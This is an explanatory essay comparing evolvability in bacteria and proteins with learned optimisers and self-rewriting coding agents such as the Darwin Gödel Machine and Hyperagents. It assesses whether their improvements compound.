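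The cause of the slowdown is harder to establish. Each beneficial mutation might make later ones less valuable, or the bacteria might have used up the best mutations first. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that the slowdown alone does little to distinguish between such explanations, because even models with no direct interactions between mutations can produce it. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the bacteria's genomes became worse at producing useful variation, though it strongly suggests that any improvement in that ability was too small to offset the growing difficulty of finding gains in an unchanging environment.

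### The rise and fall of mutators

Six of Lenski's 12 populations eventually became mutators. A higher mutation rate can speed up evolution, but de Visser and colleagues (1999) found diminishing returns in large asexual populations, where beneficial mutations already compete. Mutators adapted clearly faster only when beneficial mutations would otherwise have been scarce, for instance in small populations.

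Very high mutation rates can even limit adaptation, as Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) report in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*. They engineered bacteria with four mutation rates, the highest about 100 times normal, let the populations evolve for 3,000 generations, and tested their growth in the original environment and in more than 90 new ones.

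In some of Lenski's populations, the mutation rate later fell. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension between adaptation and genetic load* (Wielgoss et al., 2013) describes a population in which a mutation in a repair gene raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Later mutations in a second repair gene reduced the rate by 40–60%, as modifier theory predicts once fewer improvements remain to be found.

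The experiment's website, The LTEE, explains why a mutator's mutation rate is likely to fall in stages. If the rate is 100 times normal, halving it halves the harmful mutations but still leaves 50 times the normal supply of beneficial ones. Returning to the normal rate would remove nearly all the harmful mutations, but also nearly all the beneficial ones. Halving the rate can therefore be better while the population is still adapting.

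Mutation rates can fall much sooner when an environment stops getting harsher. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that in bacteria exposed to alcohol, the mutation rate dropped quickly while the alcohol concentration stayed constant. The broken repair genes had not reverted to normal, so other mutations had probably compensated for them. In both cases selection works against compounding, because it favours a faster search for improvements while they are plentiful and a slower one once they become scarce.

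The kind of mutation matters as well as the number. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes *E. coli* strains that researchers engineered to make different kinds of copying error. Strains biased towards normally rare errors had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations, while strains that exaggerated the usual bias had up to ten times fewer. Perhaps normal bacteria had already used up many of the improvements that common errors could provide. If so, a new way of searching can provide more improvements, though presumably only until the population uses those up too.

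### Proteins that tolerate mutations

Selection for present performance can raise evolvability. In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) evolved a yellow fluorescent protein in *E. coli* in two phases. During the first four rounds, some populations faced strong selection for yellow light, in which only about the brightest 20% of cells survived. Others faced weak selection, in which any cell that glowed above the background level survived, and a third set faced no selection. All the populations then went through four rounds of very strict selection for green light.

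The strongly selected populations evolved green light fastest, although the researchers had expected the weakly selected populations to have an advantage because they began the second phase with more genetic variety. The two mutations that caused the change of colour were both rarer in the strongly selected populations at the start of that phase.

Those populations did better because their proteins folded better. A protein has to fold properly to glow, so strong selection for yellow light had favoured mutations that improved folding. These mutations also helped the proteins tolerate harmful ones. During the experiment, other mutations arose about 400 times as often as the two that turned proteins green, so green proteins usually acquired other mutations too, many of them harmful. When the researchers added random mutations before the second phase, improved green variants were 3.8 times as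 common in the strongly selected populations as in the weakly selected ones, and 326 times as common as in the unselected ones.

The experiment demonstrates that selection can increase evolvability, but folding mutations also made the proteins brighter, so they could have spread even without helping later evolution. Second-order selection may also have helped, because the researchers added nearly one amino-acid change per protein in every round. At such an artificially high mutation rate, a protein that tolerates mutations has an advantage almost immediately. The experiment did not separate these two effects, so Andreas Wagner went too far when he said in a University of Zurich statement that selection for fitness and for evolvability went "hand in hand" here and that there was no need for the long controversy over whether evolvability can evolve.

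Other experiments support the link between folding and evolvability. In *Low protein expression enhances phenotypic evolvability by intensifying selection on folding stability*, Karve, Dasmeh and colleagues (2022) evolved a green fluorescent protein to glow cyan. The protein adapted better when cells made less of it, because selection then acted more strongly against versions that folded badly. *Protein stability promotes evolvability* reports that mutants of a stabilised enzyme were more likely to have new or improved functions than mutants of a less stable version.

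But stability doesn't always help. *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability* reports the opposite for a protein that affects which hosts a virus can infect. An extra copy of a gene doesn't reliably speed up evolution either. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment on bacteria with one or two copies of a fluorescent protein gene. Bacteria with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently evolve a new colour faster, and one copy often stopped working before it could acquire a new function.

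### Mutations that improve later mutations

The protein experiments do not show how many mutations increase evolvability. In *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* (2023), Andreas Wagner looked for such mutations in two existing sets of fitness measurements. One covered nearly all 8,000 possible combinations of amino acids at three positions in a bacterial protein, and the other covered 4,176 versions of a yeast RNA molecule. With data this complete, one can compare the effects of further mutations with and without any given mutation.

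Wagner called a beneficial mutation evolvability-enhancing if it improved the average effect of the next mutation. Suppose a protein has a fitness of 0.50 and its single mutants average 0.30, so a mutation lowers fitness by 0.20 on average. A beneficial mutation then raises the protein's fitness to 0.60. If mutations don't interact, the new version's single mutants will average 0.40. The beneficial mutation enhances evolvability only if they average more than 0.40.

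| | Protein | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all mutations that are beneficial and enhance evolvability | 0.39% | 5.7% |
| Share of next mutations that are beneficial, before | 20.6% | 34.3% |
| Share of next mutations that are beneficial, after | 36.3% | 50.9% |

About half of the mutations in these data are beneficial, because each change from one version to another also counts in reverse. Evolvability-enhancing mutations therefore make up just under 1% of the beneficial mutations in the protein and about 11% in the RNA. Though rare, they are more common than chance alone would produce. When Wagner randomly shuffled the fitness values among the versions, the protein had about 300 times fewer such mutations and the RNA about three times fewer.

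Wagner then simulated populations that started with low fitness and improved one mutation at a time. After three steps, protein populations with at least one evolvability-enhancing mutation had gained 7.7% more fitness than those with none. In the RNA populations, fitness was 7.0% higher. Populations with these mutations also got stuck less often, but this is weaker evidence, since a population that keeps improving has more chances to acquire such a mutation.

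The gains did not compound. By the fourth step, half of the protein populations had reached more than 90% of the maximum fitness, which left little room for improvement. Wagner also notes that mutations usually make later beneficial mutations less valuable, which may be why evolvability-enhancing mutations are rare. In the RNA, these mutations had a smaller immediate benefit than other beneficial mutations (0.04 compared with 0.11), so other mutations might outcompete them in a large population. The analysis covers only a few positions in each molecule, and mutations elsewhere might have different effects.

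### Repeated challenges and new ones

A population can get faster at making a familiar change without becoming more evolvable in general. The rapidly mutating gene in *Pseudomonas* only makes it easier to repeat a change that past selection favored, although the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) presents it as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight. The test with 24-hour switches changed the schedule but not the task. If the bacteria needed to resist an antibiotic, frequent changes in cellulose production would help little.

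Barnett and colleagues suggest that several such genes could help in new situations because their states can combine. Ten independent switches have 1,024 possible settings. A population with many switches could produce combinations that its ancestors never needed, although these would still be settings of existing genes. The additional mutations that came with early switching are a better sign of general evolvability, since they arose in other genes, but they all evolved in the same two environments.

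Adapting to one environment for 50,000 generations did not make Lenski's bacteria generally better at adapting. They had evolved without antibiotics, and tended to be more susceptible than their ancestor to the four drugs studied in *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance*. When researchers exposed them to these drugs, the evolved strains generally did not catch up with their ancestor in resistance. Some were less able to evolve resistance than others, depending on the mutations they had already acquired.

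Mutators are more generally evolvable, but they also have more harmful mutations. Better protein folding avoids much of this harm and could help proteins evolve many new functions. But Zheng and colleagues tested this with only one new colour, in a protein that already glowed. A stronger test would select proteins for one function, then compare how well they and unselected proteins evolve several unrelated functions.

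## Experiments with learned optimisers and discovered learning algorithms

A bacterium's DNA repair genes affect how it mutates, and selection can change them like any other gene. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is the learning rule, the procedure a system uses to change itself in response to experience. Engineers usually write this rule by hand, but a computer can also try different rules and keep the ones that train the best models.

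### One cycle of selection on a learning rule

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the computer measures the network's error, called the loss, and calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. An optimiser then sets how far each weight moves. People designed the most widely used optimisers, such as Adam, its variant AdamW and the newer Muon. A learned optimiser replaces their formulas with a small neural network.

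In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained such an optimiser with two nested loops. In each cycle, the outer loop makes two copies of the optimiser, adding a small random change to one and subtracting the same change from the other. In the inner loop, each copy trains an identical new model on the same data, at first for 240 to 360 steps. The outer loop then compares the two models' losses and shifts the optimiser towards the better copy. About 1,000 machines did this in parallel on some 6,000 kinds of task.

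The outer loop scores an optimiser only by the models it trains, so the method is second-order selection by design. Training the optimiser took about 5,000 years of processor time. On new tasks, it had an average normalised loss of 0.113 without any tuning, which was better than Adam with 14 tuning attempts per task (0.152) but worse than conventional optimisers with 1,000 attempts per task (0.043).

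### Settings that evolve during training

Engineers had selected learning rules with less computation long before this. In the 1960s and 1970s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolutionary algorithms that adjust their own mutation sizes. One of Rechenberg's rules increases the mutation size when more than a fifth of mutations are improvements and reduces it otherwise. In Schwefel's version, each candidate solution has its own mutation size, which its offspring inherit with small changes, much like R in Numeric Fitness World.

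Max Jaderberg and colleagues brought a similar idea to neural networks in 2017 with population-based training. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. Many models train in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights. At regular intervals, copies of the best quarter replace the worst quarter, and the copies' settings change slightly. Because a copy inherits both weights and settings, good settings spread along with the weights they helped to produce.

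Selection can also spread bad settings. Lowering the learning rate often improves a model immediately but makes it harder to find better solutions later. Models with low rates therefore win the early comparisons and replace the others, and the next comparison favours still lower rates. Doulazmi and colleagues note that in long runs, population-based training can perform worse than random search, which tries settings at random and never selects among models partway through.

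### Short-horizon bias

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) explains why short tests favour low learning rates. The loss is like a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Large steps move the model along the floor quickly, but noise in the data makes it bounce between the sides. Smaller steps stop the bouncing, which lowers the loss at once, but they make progress along the floor very slow.

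A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. It has one steep, noisy direction and one that is a hundred times less steep. The loss starts at 0.67.

| Learning rate | Loss after 20 steps | Loss after 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.05) throughout | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| High (0.5) throughout | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| High for 200 steps, then low | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The low rate would look best in a 20-step test, but it is the worst of the three after 250 steps. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on neural networks, 100-step tests led to learning rates that were too low by several orders of magnitude. Longer tests reduce the problem but take more computation, and the outer loop may need thousands of them.

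Selection for early gains similarly lowered mutation rates in Clune and colleagues' digital organisms. In both cases, the bias depends on the problem. Mutation rates evolved to be far too low only where fitness valleys were wide. In Wu and colleagues' model, the greedy choice is also the best long-term choice if there is no noise or if every direction is equally steep. The main difference is that a developer can run a longer test, whereas natural selection favours lineages that are ahead now, even if others would do better later.

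### Remedies for short-horizon bias

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), by Valentin Dalibard and Max Jaderberg, tested selecting for the speed of improvement instead of the current score. The method matched a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while ordinary population-based training lowered the learning rate too early. Doulazmi and colleagues object that fast improvement now is still only an uncertain guide to later performance.

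Their remedy is to run four groups of models and select within each group at a different interval, the longest 50 times the shortest. If a model from a slower-selecting group beats one from a faster group, the faster group copies its weights and settings. In the reverse case, the slower group copies only the weights. The slower group thus benefits from the faster group's training without adopting settings that may have favoured short-term gains, much as recombination separates a beneficial mutation from the mutator gene that caused it. On simulated robot-control tasks, this method achieved higher long-term scores than ordinary population-based training.

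Most methods for training learned optimisers start every practice run with an untrained model, so the optimiser gets far more practice at the beginning of training than at the end. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) save each model at its lowest loss, the point after which training stalled or went wrong, and start many of the later runs from there. Starting from saved models makes the outer loop unstable, so the learned optimiser begins by imitating AdamW or Muon and gradually takes over.

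The learned optimiser was trained on four small image-recognition tasks, which took less than seven hours on one high-end graphics processor. It then trained language models with 30 million and 124 million weights to a lower loss than either AdamW or Muon did, but Muon reached a lower loss than the learned optimiser on a model with 1.3 billion weights. That model was also trained on about four times as much text as the 124-million-weight model, so the learned optimiser's worse result may be due to the model's size, the length of the run or both.

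### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

An optimiser computes how to change a model's weights to move towards a given goal. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the learning rule must also determine what the agent should learn from each experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), an earlier attempt to discover such a rule automatically, trained the rule on simple tasks such as grid worlds and then used it on Atari video games.

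The best-known result so far is DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the *Nature* study. Each agent produces probabilities for its possible actions and a set of predictions to which the researchers assign no meaning. The learning rule is a neural network that reads the agent's actions, predictions and rewards and sets targets for its next outputs. The outer loop runs many agents in different games, measures how well they do, and calculates how to change the rule to increase their reward.

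The rule starts out random, so the agents learn nothing useful at first. By the end, the rule had come to use the unassigned predictions to anticipate large rewards and how random the agent's choices would soon be. Human-designed rules usually train agents to predict future reward, but these predictions had no preset target.

Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the DiscoRL learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then used it unchanged to train new agents on two unfamiliar collections of games. To produce the second version, Disco103, they added those collections to the training set, and they tested the rule on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes Disco103 as matching or surpassing human-designed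 rules of one major type on Atari, Crafter and the Procgen games.

A smaller test in November 2026 gave more mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed rule from 2015, and with a rule discovered on 16 randomly generated games. The table shows the average score of five agents on each game, where higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
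|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 clearly beat DQN only on Qbert, and on Breakout it was hardly better than an untrained rule. But the comparison disadvantaged Disco103, because the agents were small, received the Atari console's memory contents instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps, whereas DiscoRL's agents trained for up to 200 million during discovery. The test shows that a rule discovered under one set of conditions can lose its advantage under another.

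Discovery also needs a lot of computing power. According to Gaspard, discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips. Oh and colleagues found that the rule improved as they added more games, more varied games and more experience. All of these are outside inputs, so a better rule obtained this way isn't evidence of compounding.

### AI agents in the outer loop

In recent experiments, AI agents take over the outer loop. An agent reads the results of earlier attempts, so it can target a known weakness instead of making random changes. It then writes a new optimiser in code and tests it.

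The largest comparison is Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which had covered 153 runs by 18 models as of August 2026. The models worked as agents, searching for an optimiser that trains a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The table shows the best run for some of the models.

| Model | Steps saved in the first 24 hours | Steps saved per day after that | Best result | Length of run (days) |
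|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 81 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | – | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, but about half of its progress came on the first day. The other long runs also slowed. The agents could learn from their earlier attempts, but what they learned did not make up for further savings getting harder to find.

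Across models, the trend is the opposite. Opus 5 saved more than twice as many steps in its first day as the older Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol saved more than twice as many as GPT-5.5. Newer models are thus better at this kind of improvement, as Good's argument requires. However, these are single runs, and the comparison gives no evidence that optimisers found by the older models helped to train the newer ones.

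Other agents have found improvements to Muon. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), agents found that Muon converges faster if it normalises its running average of past gradients before its main calculation. The researchers call this an initial direction because they tested only one type of model on one dataset. In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used four agents to propose, write, test and review optimisers built from a list of standard components. The best optimiser the agents found, RS-MR, beat Muon in the researchers' own tests. They chose it by its results in long training runs rather than short tests alone, which is another remedy for short-horizon bias.

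When OPTScientist keeps failing, it can also change how it searches by adding operations to the language in which it writes optimisers. This widens the range of optimisers it can propose later. These additions are modifiers in the biological sense, although the agents and the program that checks their candidates stay the same.

An agent can also adjust the optimiser while a model is training. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 monitored a training run and rewrote the optimiser's code as problems appeared. On a small Amharic language model, this reduced the error from 83.48 to 81.11 bits per sentence. Tuning the original recipe's learning rate by trial and error did slightly better, at 80.89, and adding the agent to the tuned recipe reduced the error only to 80.73. The agent mainly saved the work of searching for a good recipe here. It retains nothing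 between runs, so it doesn't improve with practice.

In *A-Train* (2026), agents revise a whole training program, and each round starts from the last accepted version, so improvements carry over. The paper counts a search as worthwhile only if repeated training runs can save at least as many resources as the search uses. But the accepted program trains other models, so it doesn't improve the agents that write the next version. Agents also remain some way from doing AI research unaided. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that AI cannot yet automate this work, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

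### Optimisers that train their successors

For a learning rule to speed up its own improvement, the outer loop, which trains the rule, has to use it. Most current work doesn't do this. Huang and colleagues' outer loop uses AdamW, and Gaspard's uses Adam. The experiments whose outer loop did use the learned rule date from 2020 and 2021.

In the first experiment, Metz and colleagues took their finished optimiser, which Adam had trained, and used it in place of Adam to train new optimisers from scratch. For 10,000 outer steps, it did about as well as Adam. After that, the new optimisers got worse. The first optimiser had been trained on runs of up to 10,000 steps, so the researchers suspect that it needed training on longer ones, which would be short-horizon bias one level up. The first optimiser also made no progress without a safeguard the researchers had originally set up for Adam. This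 was one round of feedback, and it didn't raise the rate of improvement.

The second experiment did not use Adam at all. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) started with ten random optimisers and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, together with the optimiser that had been training it, so that an optimiser that was good at training others could spread too.

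At first, the optimisers learned slowly or failed completely, because their trainers were random too. After several days, some were as good as Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. They then trained one another faster and ended up better than Adam with a learning rate tuned to each task, at least on the kinds of task they had practised. The run lasted ten days on 500,000 processor cores, long enough for about 80 rounds of selection at one every three hours.

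This is the closest any of these experiments came to compounding, since earlier improvements raised the rate of improvement. But Metz and colleagues give no figure for the acceleration and report no plateau, so it isn't clear how long it would have lasted. The optimisers also started from almost nothing, so the acceleration could have come from a one-time change from trainers that didn't work to trainers that did, even if further improvements to the trainers made little difference. The researchers could have distinguished this from compounding by freezing the trainers once they matched Adam and checking whether progress slowed.

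To close the loop with AI agents, a developer would use the optimiser that one agent finds to train the next agent. Fable 5's best optimiser needs 17% fewer steps than the starting recipe. If that saving held for large models, and each step took as much computation as before, the developer could train the next agent for about 21% more steps with the same total computing power. The rate of improvement would rise only if that agent then found a larger saving than Fable 5 did, starting from a recipe that was already better. None of the agent experiments has included such a round.

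## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

If an AI agent discovers a better optimiser, its successors benefit only if someone trains them with it. A coding agent can skip this training step because its harness is ordinary code. It can edit the harness, then use the edited version to make the next edit. In most of the experiments below, the model stays the same and only the harness evolves.

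### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. *Goedel Machines* includes a theorem that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits of what a system can prove. But nobody can prove that a new search tool will make a coding agent better at fixing bugs, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested rewrites instead of requiring proof that they were beneficial.

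Their system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps, 80 times in the main experiments:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The AI model studies the log of one of the parent's attempts at a task and describes one general improvement to the parent's code.
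3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts 10 coding tasks, and about 50 more if it can still edit code. Every copy that works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The evolved agents viewed and replaced particular lines instead of whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the starting harness scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

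Much of the system could not change. The model that made the edits was always Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The tests, the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive, and the instructions for the second step were also fixed.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with each of two parts removed in turn. When the original agent made every edit, scores rose at first, then levelled off. Without an archive, the system always edited its latest version, and one bad edit made later progress harder. The full system did better than both. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, had scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. These dips are small fitness valleys, like those that held back digital organisms in the 2008 study led by Jeff Clune, who also co-wrote this paper. An archive also meets the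 condition in Lu and colleagues' theorem that more than one lineage must survive. Barnett and colleagues replaced failed lineages of bacteria, but an archive goes further by letting an abandoned branch start growing again.

Comparison with the run in which the original agent made every edit suggests that better coding agents made better edits. But the two runs soon had different archives, so the improvers were working on different agents. Zhang and colleagues also had to assume that an agent with a high coding score is good at improving itself.

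### Selecting agents by their descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025). They found that a high-scoring agent may have unproductive descendants, while a lower-scoring one may have descendants that improve more. Their system therefore chooses each parent by the test results of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the system estimates an agent's promise as (passes + 1) / (tests + 2), counting the tests of the agent and all its descendants. For example, agent A could score higher than agent B on its own tests but get a lower estimate once their descendants' tests are counted.

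| Agent | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Estimate from own tests | Estimate from whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 75% | 50% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 24 of 30 | 58% | 74% |

The system draws a random number around each agent's estimate and makes the agent with the highest draw the parent. The spread of an agent's draws shrinks as its tests accumulate. B would draw a higher number than A about 99% of the time. An untested agent has a wide spread, so it is still chosen occasionally.

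The system also reduces testing. It runs one test at a time, mostly on agents that look promising. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a fixed power, has reached the number of agents. With a power of 0.6, 200 tests allow 24 agents.

This is second-order selection, but the clade estimate measures how well an agent's descendants perform, not how much they improve on the agent. An agent that scores 80% and whose children also score 80% ranks above one that scores 40% and whose children score 60%, although only the second produced children better than itself. A new agent has no descendants, so the system can judge it only by its own score.

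Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine, using the same starting agent and about 800 tests per run. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine averaged 88.3% over three runs and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%, a difference of one task. With a different model and one run each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine was one task behind. It was much faster, though, taking about 16 hours with the first model, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

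In the same comparison, the two systems gained 27 and 28 points on the 60 tasks that guided their evolution, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot stayed within 1.3 points of the starting agent's. Almost all of the gain was specific to those 60 tasks. The original Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements transferred better, since the agent it evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

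### More evidence for each edit

The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine but gives the editing agent more evidence for each edit. Earlier systems based each edit on one attempt at one task. The new system can also compare the same agent's attempts at two tasks, or two lineages' attempts at the same task.

Its designers explain the benefit with a simple model. Suppose a task depends on five parts of the harness, one of which is faulty. After one failure, any of the five could be the cause, so editing one at random has a 20% chance of reaching the faulty part. If the agent fails a second task for the same reason, and the two tasks share only two parts, editing one of those two at random has a 50% chance.

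Both systems then had 200 tests and 24 edits to improve the same agent. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's 93.2%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the scores in the same order were 68.3%, 73.3% and 78.3%. The Mendel agent that evolved on Polyglot also improved on SWE-bench Pro, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley agent fell to 13.3%.

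Comparing lineages seems to have mattered most, since the Polyglot score dropped to 74.6% without it. The comparison is similar to recombination, except that the agent reads how an agent from another lineage solved the task and writes its own version instead of copying the other agent's code.

But 74.6% is also lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though the reduced system still had one extra kind of comparison. Either that comparison lowers the score on its own, which seems unlikely, or chance can shift these results by several points. The researchers acknowledge that they could do only a few repeat runs.

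### Improvement without testing

Ren and colleagues built a system, ELITE, that never tests its agents on tasks while they evolve. In each generation, it proposes seven improvements to the current agent and writes each into a separate copy. It then reads the seven programs, works out which changes are compatible, and combines those changes in a new agent. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes basic checks, such as whether it starts up and can call its tools.

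| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 | $8 |

ELITE came within three points of the others on the tasks they had practised on, and scored higher on the other two benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also tried testing the seven copies and keeping the best one instead of combining them. In a single run, this raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 91.7% but lowered the other two scores.

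ELITE eliminates offspring that don't function but never favours the better of those that do. An organism that evolved this way would not be expected to adapt. ELITE's gains must therefore come mainly from the AI model's existing knowledge of what makes a good harness. Much of the other self-editing agents' progress may have the same source, in which case their rising scores are weak evidence about selection. The basic checks were still essential, because without them the average score on the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

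If the model supplies most of the ideas, its ability also limits how far the harness can improve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports gains of 15 to 39 points on four sets of text-based games but none on NetHack, a much harder game. The model played NetHack too badly for changes to the harness to help, and its scores were little help in choosing which changes to keep.

### An improver that can edit itself

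The Darwin Gödel Machine works best on coding tasks, because getting better at another kind of task, such as reviewing papers, would not make an agent better at editing code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task-solving agent and an improver in one program. The improver can edit the whole program, including itself, and starts with only the instruction to modify any part of the code.

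The archive works much as before. Each agent has a weight, which determines how likely it is to become a parent:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) ÷ (1 + number of working children)

Here *m* is the average of the three highest scores in the archive. If *m* is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 and has four children has a weight of 0.10, while an agent that scores 0.4 and has no children has a weight of 0.12. The system therefore keeps returning to agents that have few children.

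The agents had two tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores over five runs on test tasks the agents had not practised on.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
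| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than the versions with a fixed improver or without an archive. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant.

The zeros for paper review are misleading. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so most of the rise to 0.710 could come from learning the format. The scoring rules also made it harder to score above zero, because an agent that failed an early check on either task received zero for all remaining tests on both. The robot results are probably better evidence, although some early failures there were also caused by programs that didn't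 run.

The improvers had added a performance tracker and a memory to themselves. The tracker recorded which changes had raised scores. The memory held conclusions and plans, such as a note that one version was too harsh on papers and that its reasoning should be combined with another version's better balance.

### Measuring an improver's skill

Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure, improvement@k (imp@k), to test whether the improvers had become better at improving. They freeze an improver, let it produce *k* new task agents, and record how far the best of them outscores the agent the improver started from. Since the improver can't change during the test, the result reflects the skill it already has.

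One experiment took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them 50 attempts at a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It also transferred the improver and the task agent separately.

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This test changes only the inherited component, as Sunehag requires before crediting that component with a later gain. Its result is the best evidence in these experiments that an improver acquired a general skill. However, the starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the 0.620 reflects the improver's ability to find and fix a formatting fault, which the original improver usually could not do.

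The next experiment tested for compounding. The improvers could edit themselves again, and the system ran for 200 iterations on mathematics grading. It reached a median of 0.640 when it started from the transferred agents and 0.610 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Compared with the imp@50 result, this looks like saturation. A frozen improver had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations, so running four times as many iterations and letting the improver keep improving itself added about 0.01. The earlier experience probably sped up progress without raising the final score much. A human-built grader scored 0.670, and the system reached 0.700 when it started from that grader. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

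### Old and new improvers from the same start

Few studies compare improvers directly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 26 studies that claimed to produce a better improver. Only four started an earlier and a later improver from the same point with the same budget. Another seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, which shows that letting the improver change is useful but not that the later version is better at the same job.

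Equal budgets are hard to arrange. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing gains per test, per unit of text processed and per hour, because the same number of generations can use very different amounts of resources.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that its revised improver outperformed the original on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. But its gains levelled off in the fifth round, only one round later than without the revisions.

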